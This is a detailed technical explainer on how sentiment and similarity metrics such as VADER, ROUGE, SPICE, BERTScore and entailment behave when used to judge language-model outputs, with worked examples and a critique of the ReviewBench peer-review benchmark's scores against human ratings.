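Hutto and Gilbert set the size of some of these adjustments by writing variations on 30 tweets, such as "Another good phone interview" with exclamation marks, capitals or the word "extremely". They had 30 people rate how strong each version sounded and used the average differences. The table uses the values for the version in the Python library NLTK, from *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* by Hutto, Klein and colleagues. We calculated the scores by hand, assuming that only the words whose ratings are given above affect them.

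| Rule | Example | Sum | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "the plan is good" | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| An intensifier such as "very" adds 0.293 | "the plan is very good" | 2.19 | 0.49 |
| Capitals add 0.733 | "the plan is GOOD" | 2.63 | 0.56 |
| Each exclamation mark adds 0.292, up to four | "the plan is good!" | 2.19 | 0.49 |
| A negation up to three words earlier multiplies by −0.74 | "the plan is not good" | −1.41 | −0.34 |
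| "But" halves what precedes it and multiplies what follows by 1.5 | "the food here is great, but the service is horrible" | −2.20 | −0.49 |

VADER multiplies a negated word's sentiment score by −0.74 rather than −1, so "not good" comes out milder than "bad". Hutto and Gilbert report that checking the three preceding words catches nearly 90% of the cases in which a negation reverses the sentiment. This check misses the negation in "not something anyone would call good", which still scores 0.44.

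VADER gives R, "the plan is good and the costs are low", a score of 0.44, based only on "good". B adds "not" and scores −0.34 because VADER has a rule for negation. Adding "not" hardly changes the ROUGE, SPICE and BERTScore scores.

The word "low" could change both results. VADER gives a word the same rating whatever it describes, so a negative rating that suits "low quality" also applies to "low costs". If "low" were rated −1, for example, R would fall to 0.23 and B to −0.53, and VADER would score the plan's second advantage as negative.

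Technical terms cause the same problem. Kelber's *Sentiment Analysis* prints part of the word list, which rates "argument" −1.5, "adversarial" −1.5 and "attack" −2.1. The neutral sentence "the paper tests an adversarial attack" therefore scores −0.68, exactly the same as one of Kelber's example customer reviews, which calls a product overpriced, useless and a waste of money. Another review calls a product garbage and a dumpster fire but scores 0.44, the same as "the plan is good". It advises readers to do themselves a favor and save their money, and VADER probably counts "favor" and "save" as praise.

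Researchers often turn the compound score into a label, but they use different cut-offs. Hutto and Gilbert counted scores between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral, and *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) also starts positive sentiment at 0.05. The project's documentation, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, puts the limits at −0.5 and 0.5. R is positive and B is negative under the narrower limits, but both are neutral under the wider ones, where comparing their labels would show full consistency.

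### Why long texts drift to the extremes

The sum s grows with the number of rated words, but the compound score cannot exceed 1. Sums of 10, 20 and 40 give 0.93, 0.98 and 0.995. A page of 20 sentences, each with one mildly positive word rated 1, has a sum of 20 and scores 0.98. A one-line rave with three words rated 3.1 has a sum of 9.3 and scores only 0.92.

Long texts also tend to get extreme scores when their positive and negative words balance on average. Suppose that the ratings in a text are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. The sum of n ratings then has a standard deviation of 2√n. With 10 rated words, about 21% of such texts would score above 0.9 or below −0.9. With 100, about 69% would, split evenly between the two extremes. If an output and a human text each have 100 such words, they will score at opposite extremes about a quarter of the time by chance.

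Some of VADER's rules give odd results when applied to a whole document. In the NLTK version, the first "but" halves every rating before it and multiplies every rating after it by 1.5, even if the text continues for pages. Having four question marks anywhere in the text pushes the total 0.96 further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. This could affect the score of a peer review that ends with a list of questions.

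### Averaging by sentence

The usual remedy is to score each sentence and average the results, as the project notes on Ecosyste.ms describe for longer texts. The page of 20 mild sentences then scores 0.25 instead of 0.98, because each sentence has a sum of 1 and 1/√16 is 0.25. A longer page of similar sentences would get the same score.

This choice can change survey scores considerably. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026), a study of what people think of products, used VADER in two tests. One scored a respondent's chosen words and explanations separately and averaged the scores, and the other joined all five pairs into one text. If each of five answers contained "good" and no other rated word, the average would be 0.44, but the joined text would score 0.93.

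Scoring each sentence separately also avoids most of the effect of an apparent error in the NLTK code. When a word occurs more than once, the code looks up the position of its first occurrence each time and checks for negation there. By our reading, it assigns 1.9 to both uses of "good" in "The writing is good. The experiments are not good." and scores the whole text 0.70. Applying the negation correctly would give 0.13. Scoring the sentences separately gives 0.44 and −0.34, which average 0.05.

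Averaging creates a different problem because it gives every sentence the same weight. If we replace one of the 20 mild sentences with "the main result is bad", the average falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, though a reader might consider that sentence the verdict on the whole paper. Sentences without rated words score 0 and pull the average towards neutral, so adding plain description makes a writer seem less enthusiastic.

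### Agreement with human ratings

On 4,200 tweets, VADER's scores correlated with the average ratings of 20 people at r = 0.881, about as well as a single rater's did (0.888). VADER was also better than a single rater at sorting the tweets into positive, neutral and negative, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.84.

The second result is probably less surprising than it sounds. Hutto and Gilbert used the same narrow neutral band for all normalized scores, so a person who rates a mild tweet 0 may be marked wrong because the average of 20 people's ratings falls just outside the band. The test set also included 200 tweets written to test the rules. The researchers had apparently used these same tweets to set the adjustments, though they make up less than 5% of the total.

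Hutto and Gilbert also tested VADER on 10,605 snippets from film reviews, 3,708 from product reviews and 5,190 from opinion articles in *The New York Times*. According to sentibank's *VADER*, a guide to sentiment word lists, VADER had the highest F1 of eight word lists on all four kinds of text. But the snippets were about a sentence long, so these tests don't measure how well VADER scores a whole review or article.

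Agreement was weaker in other tests. In *Sentiment Analysis of Acceptance TVET Online Courses on the Skill Academy App*, VADER's labels for app reviews matched the users' star ratings with a Cohen's κ of 0.533, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Multimodal Sentiment and Emotion Analysis Framework for Personalized Health Coaching Messages* reports an accuracy of 69% for VADER and 88% for a RoBERTa model on synthetic health-coaching messages. VADER took under a millisecond per message and RoBERTa about ten, so speed is a weak reason to prefer VADER unless the collection is very large.

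Large language models generally classify sentiment better. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, cites work covering 12 languages in which correlations with human annotators were 0.59 to 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.20 to 0.30 for methods based on word lists. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 matched the majority label on posts in online health communities 83% of the time without examples and 86% with them, and that Llama 3.1 405B was more accurate.

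*Public Health Discussions on Social Media* seems to point the other way. It compared automatic labels for YouTube comments with manual ones and found a κ of 0.254 for VADER but only 0.105 for ChatGPT 4.0. ChatGPT was nevertheless more accurate, at 88% against 74%. We calculate from the published precision, recall and accuracy that only about 12% of the comments were positive, so labelling every comment negative would also have been 88% accurate. ChatGPT came close to doing that, since it found only 8% of the positive comments, while VADER found 65%. However, VADER's precision on positive comments was 0.26, so most of its positive labels were wrong.

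Language models can also disagree with one another. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Appraise Social Media Narratives on Breast Reduction Procedures*, two people and two language models, ChatGPT and Claude, labeled 1,299 comments. Agreement between the two people was κ = 0.898, but between the two models it was only 0.526. ChatGPT labeled 23% of the comments negative, compared with 7% for Claude and 9% and 11% for the two people. Anyone replacing VADER with a language model therefore still needs to check it against human labels on the texts they are studying.

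VADER fails most clearly when a text conveys emotion without naming it. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) introduced a set of short clinical stories that evoke emotions without using emotion words, and scored them with VADER to check that they contained none. For six of eight emotions, the median score had the wrong sign. Stories of amazement had a median of −0.450, and stories of rage, grief and loathing had medians slightly above zero. VADER was scoring words for events, such as "death" and "violations". The stories are a deliberately hard case, but good fiction also often conveys emotion without naming it.

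### Two measures of sentiment consistency

"Sentiment consistency" can mean that outputs match a human text in tone or that they match one another. In *GenAug*, Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2020) measured both. They trained GPT-2 on Yelp reviews, gave it the first half of each of 2,000 other reviews, and had it write 100 continuations of each. They then scored every complete text from 0 to 1 with a BERT model they had trained to predict a review's star rating.

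SENTSTD is the standard deviation of the 100 scores for one prompt, averaged over all prompts. SENTDIFF is the average difference between the continuations' scores and the original review's score. Lower values of both mean more consistent sentiment, but one can be low while the other is high. For example, if every continuation scores 0.9 and the original review scores 0.2, SENTSTD is 0 but SENTDIFF is 0.7.

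The description of SENTDIFF doesn't specify whether to average the continuations' scores before or after calculating the distance from the original review's score. Suppose the original review scores 0.5, and the model writes 50 continuations that score 0.1 and 50 that score 0.9. SENTDIFF is 0.4 if we average the distances, but 0 if we average the scores first, even though none of the continuations has the tone of the original. Feng and colleagues also scored each continuation together with its prompt, which is half of the original review. This shared text probably makes the continuations look closer in sentiment to the original than they are.

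Researchers can calculate either measure with VADER instead of a trained model, but the compound score then distorts the distances between texts. Two long texts with sums of 10 and 40 have compound scores that differ by only 0.06. Two shorter texts with much closer sums, −3 and 3, have compound scores that differ by 1.22.

### Sentiment and stance

Sentiment is the tone of a text, while *stance* is the position it takes on a question. Consider these two sentences:

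- "the plan is good and the timing is bad"
- "the plan is bad and the timing is good"

They disagree on both points, but each has a sum of −0.6 and a compound score of −0.15. The distance between their scores is 0, so they count as perfectly consistent.

VADER can score polite criticism as praise. "We appreciate the ambitious aims of the paper, yet its data show the opposite of what it reports" scores 0.70, because "appreciate" is rated 1.7 and "ambitious" 2.1, and the criticism contains no rated word. Replacing "yet" with "but" lowers the score only to 0.44. A blunter version, "the data show the opposite of what the paper reports", scores 0. The polite and blunt versions make the same objection, but their scores differ by 0.70, much more than the scores of the two contradictory sentences about the plan.

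In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 play residents of Chicago and Houston who voted on bus fares, taxes and driving fees. The two models arrived at similar average preferences, although GPT-4o gave its reasons in a uniformly positive tone and Claude's tone varied more. Comparing sentiment alone would therefore have overstated their disagreement.

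Some studies use "sentiment" to mean stance. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) had language models sort messages about HPV vaccination by whether they supported or discouraged it. Stance can differ from emotional tone, since a message in favour of the vaccine may talk mostly about cancer and death. On Facebook messages, Llama matched the human label for 98.0% of messages that discouraged vaccination and 91.6% of those that supported it, but only 31.1% of neutral ones. Language models can therefore identify clear positions well, at least on a familiar topic, but may be unreliable when a writer takes no side.

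### Comparing models with people in African-American English

VADER is also common in studies that compare large collections of text. For *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) collected interviews with native speakers of the dialect and tweets likely to be in it. They had three models write similar interviews and tweets, then scored every sentence with VADER. The average score was 0.135 for the human texts, 0.146 for Gemma 2, 0.160 for Llama 3 and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini.

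Random error in these averages is tiny because each source has tens of thousands of sentences, so GPT-4o-mini's sentences do contain more positive wording than the human ones, by VADER's ratings. Dunlap and McCoy conclude that the other two models were fairly similar to people in overall positivity.

However, texts with similar average scores can differ in content. When Dunlap and McCoy read ten of each model's interviews, they found many stereotyped life stories, with absent fathers, poverty, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army. They also found pride in Black history and in helping the community. Grim and uplifting passages can cancel out in an average, and VADER does not measure whether a story is a cliché.

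The texts also differed in ways that could affect the averages. The human interviews were real conversations, which stop and start, while the models wrote continuous narratives. Short replies without rated words score 0 and lower an average. Tweets made up about 55% of the human sentences and 64% of GPT-4o-mini's, so if the averages pool tweets and interviews, part of the gap could come from the different proportions.

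VADER may also score African-American English incorrectly because a second negative in the dialect can reinforce the first. For example, "it ain't never bad" means it is never bad, but VADER applies its negation rule twice, which turns "bad" positive and then negative again. The sentence scores −0.33, while "it ain't bad" scores 0.43.

Dunlap and McCoy found this construction in about 5.1% of the human interview sentences, 2.3% of Llama's, 1.9% of Gemma's and 0.2% of GPT-4o-mini's, so the error would affect human text most. The error can make a score too high or too low. VADER scores "it ain't never good" as positive, for example. Even if every such sentence in the human interviews were off by 0.76 in the same direction, as in the example with that error, the average human score would change by only about 0.04. That is too little to explain the gap between people and GPT-4o-mini, but more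 than the difference between people and Gemma.

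## Consistency between repeated answers from one model

Any score that compares two texts can also compare two answers that one model gives to the same prompt. Researchers sample K answers, y₁ to y_K, score every pair with a similarity measure s, and average the results:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} s(y_i, y_j)$$

Ten answers make 45 pairs, and 30 answers make 435. The measure s can be ROUGE, which counts shared words; BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings; or the cosine similarity between embeddings of whole answers.

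The average similarity across all pairs of answers does not show how the answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives one answer five times and an unrelated answer five times. Then 20 of the 45 pairs match perfectly, and if the other pairs score 0, the average is 0.44. Ten different answers would get the same average if every pair scored 0.44.

### High similarity as a virtue and as a fault

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked each model 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times. The average similarity was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini. They concluded that both chatbots are semantically stable sources on the subject.

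In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, including a request for a metaphor about time. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They treat this as a failure to produce varied answers and warn that it could make human thought more uniform.

These results are closer than they look because Dalla Pria and colleagues rescaled each cosine by adding 1 and halving the result. Two unrelated answers with a cosine of 0 would score 0.5. Without rescaling, the study's averages are 0.864 and 0.936. This puts GPT-5's stability score in the range that Jiang and colleagues call repetitive, although the two studies used different embedding models.

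The bird flu scores may also miss contradictions. Dalla Pria and colleagues included a question about whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe to eat. In their main analysis, they removed common English stopwords before computing embeddings. If these included "not", answers of "safe" and "not safe" could have been scored as similar. They also ran the analysis without removing stopwords, but even then an embedding may not reflect a negation.

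Dalla Pria and colleagues also reworded each question in five ways, asked each version 30 times, and compared the average embedding of each version's answers. GPT-5 scored 0.962 on this test, higher than the 0.932 for repeating one question. Averaging 30 embeddings removes most of the random variation, so the higher score does not mean that rewording changes its answers less than repetition does. We calculate that the score would be about 0.997 if rewording had no effect and the answers varied as much as in the repetition test. They acknowledge that averaging can raise the score, but still test the two results against each other.

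### What to decide before reading the score

We need to decide which parts of an answer should stay the same. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, gives the example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answers should agree on drug interactions and dangerous doses, but should offer a range of treatments. A single similarity score combines agreement on the safety information with similarity between the suggested treatments.

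What counts as a different answer also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* distinguishes eight kinds of task. For example, two solutions to a maths problem differ if they use different strategies, and two riddles differ if they have different creative elements. The researchers gave LLM judges the definition for each task and had them compare 105 pairs of answers. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view of 11 people, higher than any of the general-purpose scores, but there were only 15 pairs for each kind of task tested.

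A similarity threshold such as 0.8 also needs a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to different prompts, but note that this only shows the scale. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so they will score much higher even if their ideas differ.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on up to 50 of the same prompts. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared prompts do not explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to these prompts are.

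Labelling the ideas directly gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the original claim that the metaphors form two clusters, but they do not dispute that one idea dominates.

Replies from other models can serve as another baseline. In *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026), 100 replies from one model to the same message had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 for replies from different models. Much of the similarity between one model's replies therefore came from the model rather than the message.

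### How people rate pairs of answers

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, tested whether these scores match what people consider consistent. They used 50 questions about short stories from the CoQA dataset and 50 real chatbot prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They split the prompts about evenly among three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, and each model answered each of its prompts ten times. This gave 1,000 answers and 4,500 pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which 2,938 were unique.

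Each of 2,976 people rated five pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). Every pair had at least five ratings, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest before averaging. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.72, but the researchers calculated it after dropping those ratings, which makes agreement look higher.

The table gives Spearman's ρ between each score and the human ratings of pairs. The last column uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a 2018 model that produces one embedding per text.

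| Model and prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stories | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, chatbot | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama, stories | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama, chatbot | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, stories | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, chatbot | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

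Overall, the four scores performed almost equally well. All of them did worse on the chatbot prompts, which are closer to ordinary use.

Identical answers may have raised some of these correlations. People did not rate identical pairs, but the correlations appear to cover all 4,500 pairs, and any of these metrics can detect that two texts are identical. Only 52% of Gemma's pairs and 56% of Llama's were unique, compared with 89% of Mistral's. This could help explain why the metrics performed so much worse on Mistral's answers to the story questions, though those answers were also longer.

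Wu and colleagues then tried to estimate consistency without comparing answers. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts these into probabilities. The researchers calculated four measures of confidence for each token:

- the token's probability
- the negative logarithm of that probability
- the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads probability over many tokens
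- a ratio that shows how far the top logit is ahead of the next few

They took the mean, sum, minimum and maximum of each measure over an answer and fitted a linear combination of these 16 numbers to the human ratings.

The combination had a correlation (ρ) of 0.82 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.81 for USE. Both correlations are higher than the overall ones in the last row of the table, probably because they use averages over several pairs. The best single measure for individual answers, maximum entropy, reached 0.75.

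The new method took 0.0044 seconds to score all 1,000 answers, compared with 14 seconds for ROUGE, 23 for USE and 2,649 for BERTScore. Once fitted, it needs only one answer per prompt, but it requires access to logits, which developers of closed models often do not provide.

The comparison with USE slightly favors the new method, because only the new method was fitted to the human ratings. Wu and colleagues tested it on held-out answers, but they seem to have split the data by answer rather than by prompt. If so, fitting it to other answers to the same prompts, with similar consistency scores, could have improved its results.

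In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of open-ended answers for similarity of meaning. Embeddings of whole answers correlated less with these ratings (0.417) than ROUGE-L (0.525) or BLEU (0.538) did. The researchers had edited some pairs to change their form but not their meaning, which should have favoured embeddings.

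Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.606. An embedding of a whole answer may mostly reflect its topic, which two answers to the same prompt nearly always share.

### Agreement with the input

"Semantic consistency" can also mean that a text agrees with the data it is supposed to describe. If the data give a bridge's opening year as 1932 and a model writes 1923 ten times, its answers agree with one another but not with the data.

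In *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) tested 29 methods of measuring how well a text agrees with its input data. The inputs were *triples*, such as (bridge, opening year, 1932), and three people rated how well each text represented its triples. The test used 100 pairs of input and text from an existing dataset, WebNLG 2017, and 100 from a new dataset that could not have been in any method's training data.

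The researchers tried each method on the original triples and on a version with special characters replaced by spaces. For some of the methods, the table gives the Pearson correlation (r) between the method's scores and the average human rating. Sentence-BERT compares embeddings of whole texts, and the LLM judge score is the average of three models' scores.

| Method | WebNLG: original | WebNLG: plain text | New data: original | New data: plain text |
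|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.305 | 0.338 | 0.223 | 0.356 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.572 | 0.670 |
| BLEURT | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| Sentence-BERT, cosine | 0.518 | 0.573 | 0.654 | 0.638 |
| Three LLM judges | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |

Huidrom and colleagues conclude that word-overlap metrics are unsuitable for this task. One reason may be that a false sentence about a bridge still contains most of the words in the data. The ranking of the better methods is less certain, because a correlation of 0.635 with 100 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.74.

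The LLM judges' correlation on WebNLG fell from 0.635 to 0.367 when the researchers removed the special characters. The researchers suggest that the judges had been trained on this public dataset and recognized which inputs and texts belonged together. If so, 0.635 overstates how well the judges would do on new data in that format.

### One wrong number and one paraphrase

Suppose a user asks how much cough syrup to take, and a model gives these invented answers on three occasions:

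- "take 5 ml of the syrup twice a day after meals"
- "take 50 ml of the syrup twice a day after meals"
- "have one teaspoon every morning and evening once you have eaten"

The two answers that begin with "take" share ten of their eleven words in the same order, so their ROUGE-L is 0.91, though one dose is ten times the other. The teaspoon answer gives the same dose as the 5 ml answer but shares no words with it, so their ROUGE-L is 0.

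Averaging hides the error further. If a model gives the 5 ml answer five times and the 50 ml answer five times, the average pairwise ROUGE-L is 0.95. Embedding similarity should handle the paraphrase better, but it may also fail to reflect the difference in dose. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) studies how well recent embedding models capture numbers in context.

An *entailment* check tests whether one text must be true if another is. A classifier takes the two texts and labels their relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Under a common rule, two answers are equivalent only if each entails the other. The 5 ml and 50 ml answers should fail this test, because neither entails the other.

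The teaspoon answer might fail too, even if the classifier treats a teaspoon as about 5 ml. Taking syrup every morning and evening entails taking it twice a day, but twice a day could also mean noon and night. The answer also doesn't mention syrup. So the rule can reject answers most people would consider equivalent.

A looser rule accepts any two answers that do not contradict each other. It would accept the teaspoon answer, but also "drink plenty of water", which does not give a dose.

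Long answers are harder to compare because one label has to cover many claims. Two answers might agree on 19 points and contradict each other on the twentieth. Checking each sentence against every sentence in the other answers could find the contradiction, but 30 answers of 20 sentences each would need 348,000 checks, counting both directions.

Studies disagree on how well entailment compares with other scores. In *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for false sentences in image descriptions by checking whether a model's other answers supported them. On one dataset, the entailment check beat BERTScore for all five models, by 0.3 to 5 points out of 100 on a measure of detection accuracy.

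However, Wu and colleagues found that semantic entropy matched human ratings of consistency less well than USE did. Semantic entropy uses entailment to group answers with the same meaning, then measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. The raters used a six-point scale and could give partial credit, which this grouping does not allow.

### Consistent and wrong

If a model recommends 50 ml every time, all its answers entail one another and their average similarity can be 1, even if 50 ml is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer repeated this way a *self-consistent error*. They compared a model's most likely answer with 15 random samples, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 answers entailed one another.

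In tests of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, checking whether a model's repeated answers agree could therefore catch a smaller share of its errors.

On four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, it scored only 0.36 to 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. The low scores are almost inevitable, because the self-consistent errors included only those with no variation in meaning, and a lack of variation gives low semantic entropy, which is interpreted as confidence.

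A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues combined two detectors, one trained on the internal states of the model that wrote the answer and the other on a second model's internal states as it read the same answer. Adding the second detector raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions.

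## Ranking models with these scores: the case of ReviewBench

ReviewBench combines Distinct-4, Self-BLEU, ROUGE, SPICE and VADER in a single ranking of systems that write peer reviews. Gao and colleagues built it from 100 papers submitted to two AI conferences, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2024, with 30 accepted papers and 70 rejected ones. They also had five AI researchers rate the machine-written reviews, so we can check whether the automatic scores rank the systems as people do. (The benchmark of the same name in *ReviewGrounder* (2026) is a different one, in which a language model grades reviews against criteria specific to each paper.)

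Eight of the nine systems are general language models. The ninth is the researchers' own system, ReviewAgents, in which three "reviewer" models each write a review and an "area chair" model merges them. All four are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that were trained on human reviews.

### The scores and the ratings

The first table gives the automatic scores, all out of 100, with higher meant to be better. The BERT and VADER columns compare the sentiment of a machine-written review with that of the human-written one.

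| System | Overall | Inverse Self-BLEU | Distinct-4 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-1 | SPICE | VADER | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.39 | 89.84 | 98.88 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ReviewAgents | 54.72 | 77.60 | 96.57 | 19.27 | 42.88 | 15.75 | 86.26 | 44.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.40 | 84.39 | 98.50 | 16.26 | 39.93 | 14.78 | 86.29 | 33.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.35 | 77.64 | 99.37 | 14.40 | 37.22 | 13.57 | 83.09 | 48.13 |
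| GPT-4o | 52.75 | 82.48 | 99.26 | 16.62 | 41.35 | 14.64 | 84.32 | 30.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.00 | 69.36 | 95.51 | 16.57 | 38.06 | 14.58 | 85.70 | 30.20 |
| GLM-4 | 49.46 | 64.33 | 89.80 | 18.29 | 40.69 | 15.33 | 86.79 | 30.98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.81 | 60.94 | 87.58 | 17.83 | 40.53 | 15.24 | 84.02 | 35.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.35 | 64.93 | 94.72 | 15.56 | 29.97 | 15.18 | 84.66 | 26.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.31 | 55.70 | 82.98 | 13.90 | 30.39 | 12.95 | 81.00 | 26.23 |

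The raters scored each system from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The next table gives the scores for three of these qualities and the average of all five. For "consistency", the raters could see the human reviews and judged how closely the machine's conclusions, focus and suggestions agreed with those reviews.

| System | Consistency with human review | Clarity and organization | Constructiveness | Average of five |
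|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviewAgents | 3.99 | 4.40 | 3.43 | 3.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.94 | 4.06 | 3.94 | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 3.84 | 3.96 | 4.00 | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.82 | 3.85 | 3.62 | 3.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.09 | 3.82 | 3.78 | 3.60 |
| GLM-4 | 3.07 | 3.57 | 3.77 | 3.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.76 | 3.79 | 3.46 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.53 | 3.50 | 3.23 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.02 | 3.32 | 2.85 | 2.69 |

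### Which columns agree with the raters

ROUGE and SPICE are supposed to measure consistency with the human reviews, so they should rank the systems much as the consistency rating does. We calculated Spearman's ρ between that rating and each column over the nine systems. The paper does not report these correlations.

| Column | Gap between best and worst system | ρ with the consistency rating |
|---|---|---|
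| Distinct-4 | 16.4 | 0.85 |
| Inverse Self-BLEU | 28.7 | 0.75 |
| BERT sentiment | 21.9 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 | 12.9 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L | 5.4 | 0.33 |
| VADER sentiment | 5.8 | 0.27 |
| SPICE | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| Overall | 11.4 | 0.88 |

The two diversity scores agree best with the rating for consistency with human reviews, and SPICE agrees least, even though SPICE compares each output with a human review and the diversity scores use no human reviews.

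Three systems account for nearly all of the disagreement between the ROUGE-L ranking and the raters' ranking. The squared differences in rank sum to 80, which gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 80)/720 = 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 contributes 36 of the 80 because it ranked second with the raters but eighth on ROUGE-L. Llama 3.1 70B adds 25 and GLM-4 adds 16, because both ranked much higher on ROUGE-L than with the raters.

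The raters gave DeepSeek-R1 3.94 for consistency, almost the same as ReviewAgents, but its ROUGE-L of 14.40 is only half a point above that of Llama 3.1 8B, which the raters put last at 2.02. Anyone choosing among the eight general models by ROUGE-L would have picked GLM-4, which the raters scored 3.07.

DeepSeek-R1 may have made the same criticisms as the human reviewers in different words, or it may have written longer reviews, which lowers F1. Gao and colleagues do not report review lengths, but models can differ greatly. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), reviews of ICLR 2026 papers averaged 3,447 words for GPT-5, 1,893 for a Llama model and 454 for people. Even a review that contained every word of the human one in order would have a ROUGE-L of only 0.23 at GPT-5's average length and 0.39 at the Llama model's. The reviews in ReviewBench must have been closer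 to human length, since even DeepSeek-R1's ROUGE-1 of 0.37 would be impossible at GPT-5's length ratio. But only 5.4 points separate first from last on ROUGE-L, so a smaller difference in length could still have lowered DeepSeek-R1's rank by several places.

### Why nine systems prove little

With nine systems, rough 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are 0.43 to 0.97 for Distinct-4 and −0.42 to 0.82 for ROUGE-L. The intervals overlap widely, so a larger test might show that ROUGE-L agrees with people as well as Distinct-4 does. Removing a single system can also change the result a great deal. The ROUGE-L correlation rises to 0.55 without DeepSeek-R1 and falls to 0.05 without Llama 3.1 8B.

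The high correlation for Distinct-4 more likely comes from differences in the models' general ability than from Distinct-4 measuring agreement with reviewers. Weaker models repeat stock sentences more, which lowers Distinct-4, and they also write worse reviews, which lowers the ratings. Llama 3.1 8B came last on Distinct-4 and on all five ratings.

Distinct-4 also correlates with ratings that have nothing to do with the human reviews, at 0.83 for constructiveness and 0.87 for clarity, as we would expect if general ability is the shared cause. The correlation could disappear among models of similar ability.

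The ratings also have problems. The raters' rankings for clarity and consistency are identical except that GLM-4 and Qwen swap places, a correlation of 0.98. Clearer reviews may agree more with human ones, or the raters may have formed one general impression of each review and let it influence both scores. Gao and colleagues do not say how many reviews each person rated or how well the raters agreed, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between two systems is noise.

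Noise in the automatic scores also matters, especially for SPICE. Eight of the nine systems score between 13.57 and 15.75, so small random errors could easily reorder them. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that SPICE measures the wrong thing, although its treatment of negation is a good reason to suspect that it does.

### What the overall score rewards

The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven columns, so a column affects the ranking more when the systems differ more on it. Going from the worst inverse Self-BLEU to the best adds 28.7/7, or 4.1 points, to a system's overall score, compared with 0.4 points for SPICE. Inverse Self-BLEU therefore counts about ten times as much as SPICE.

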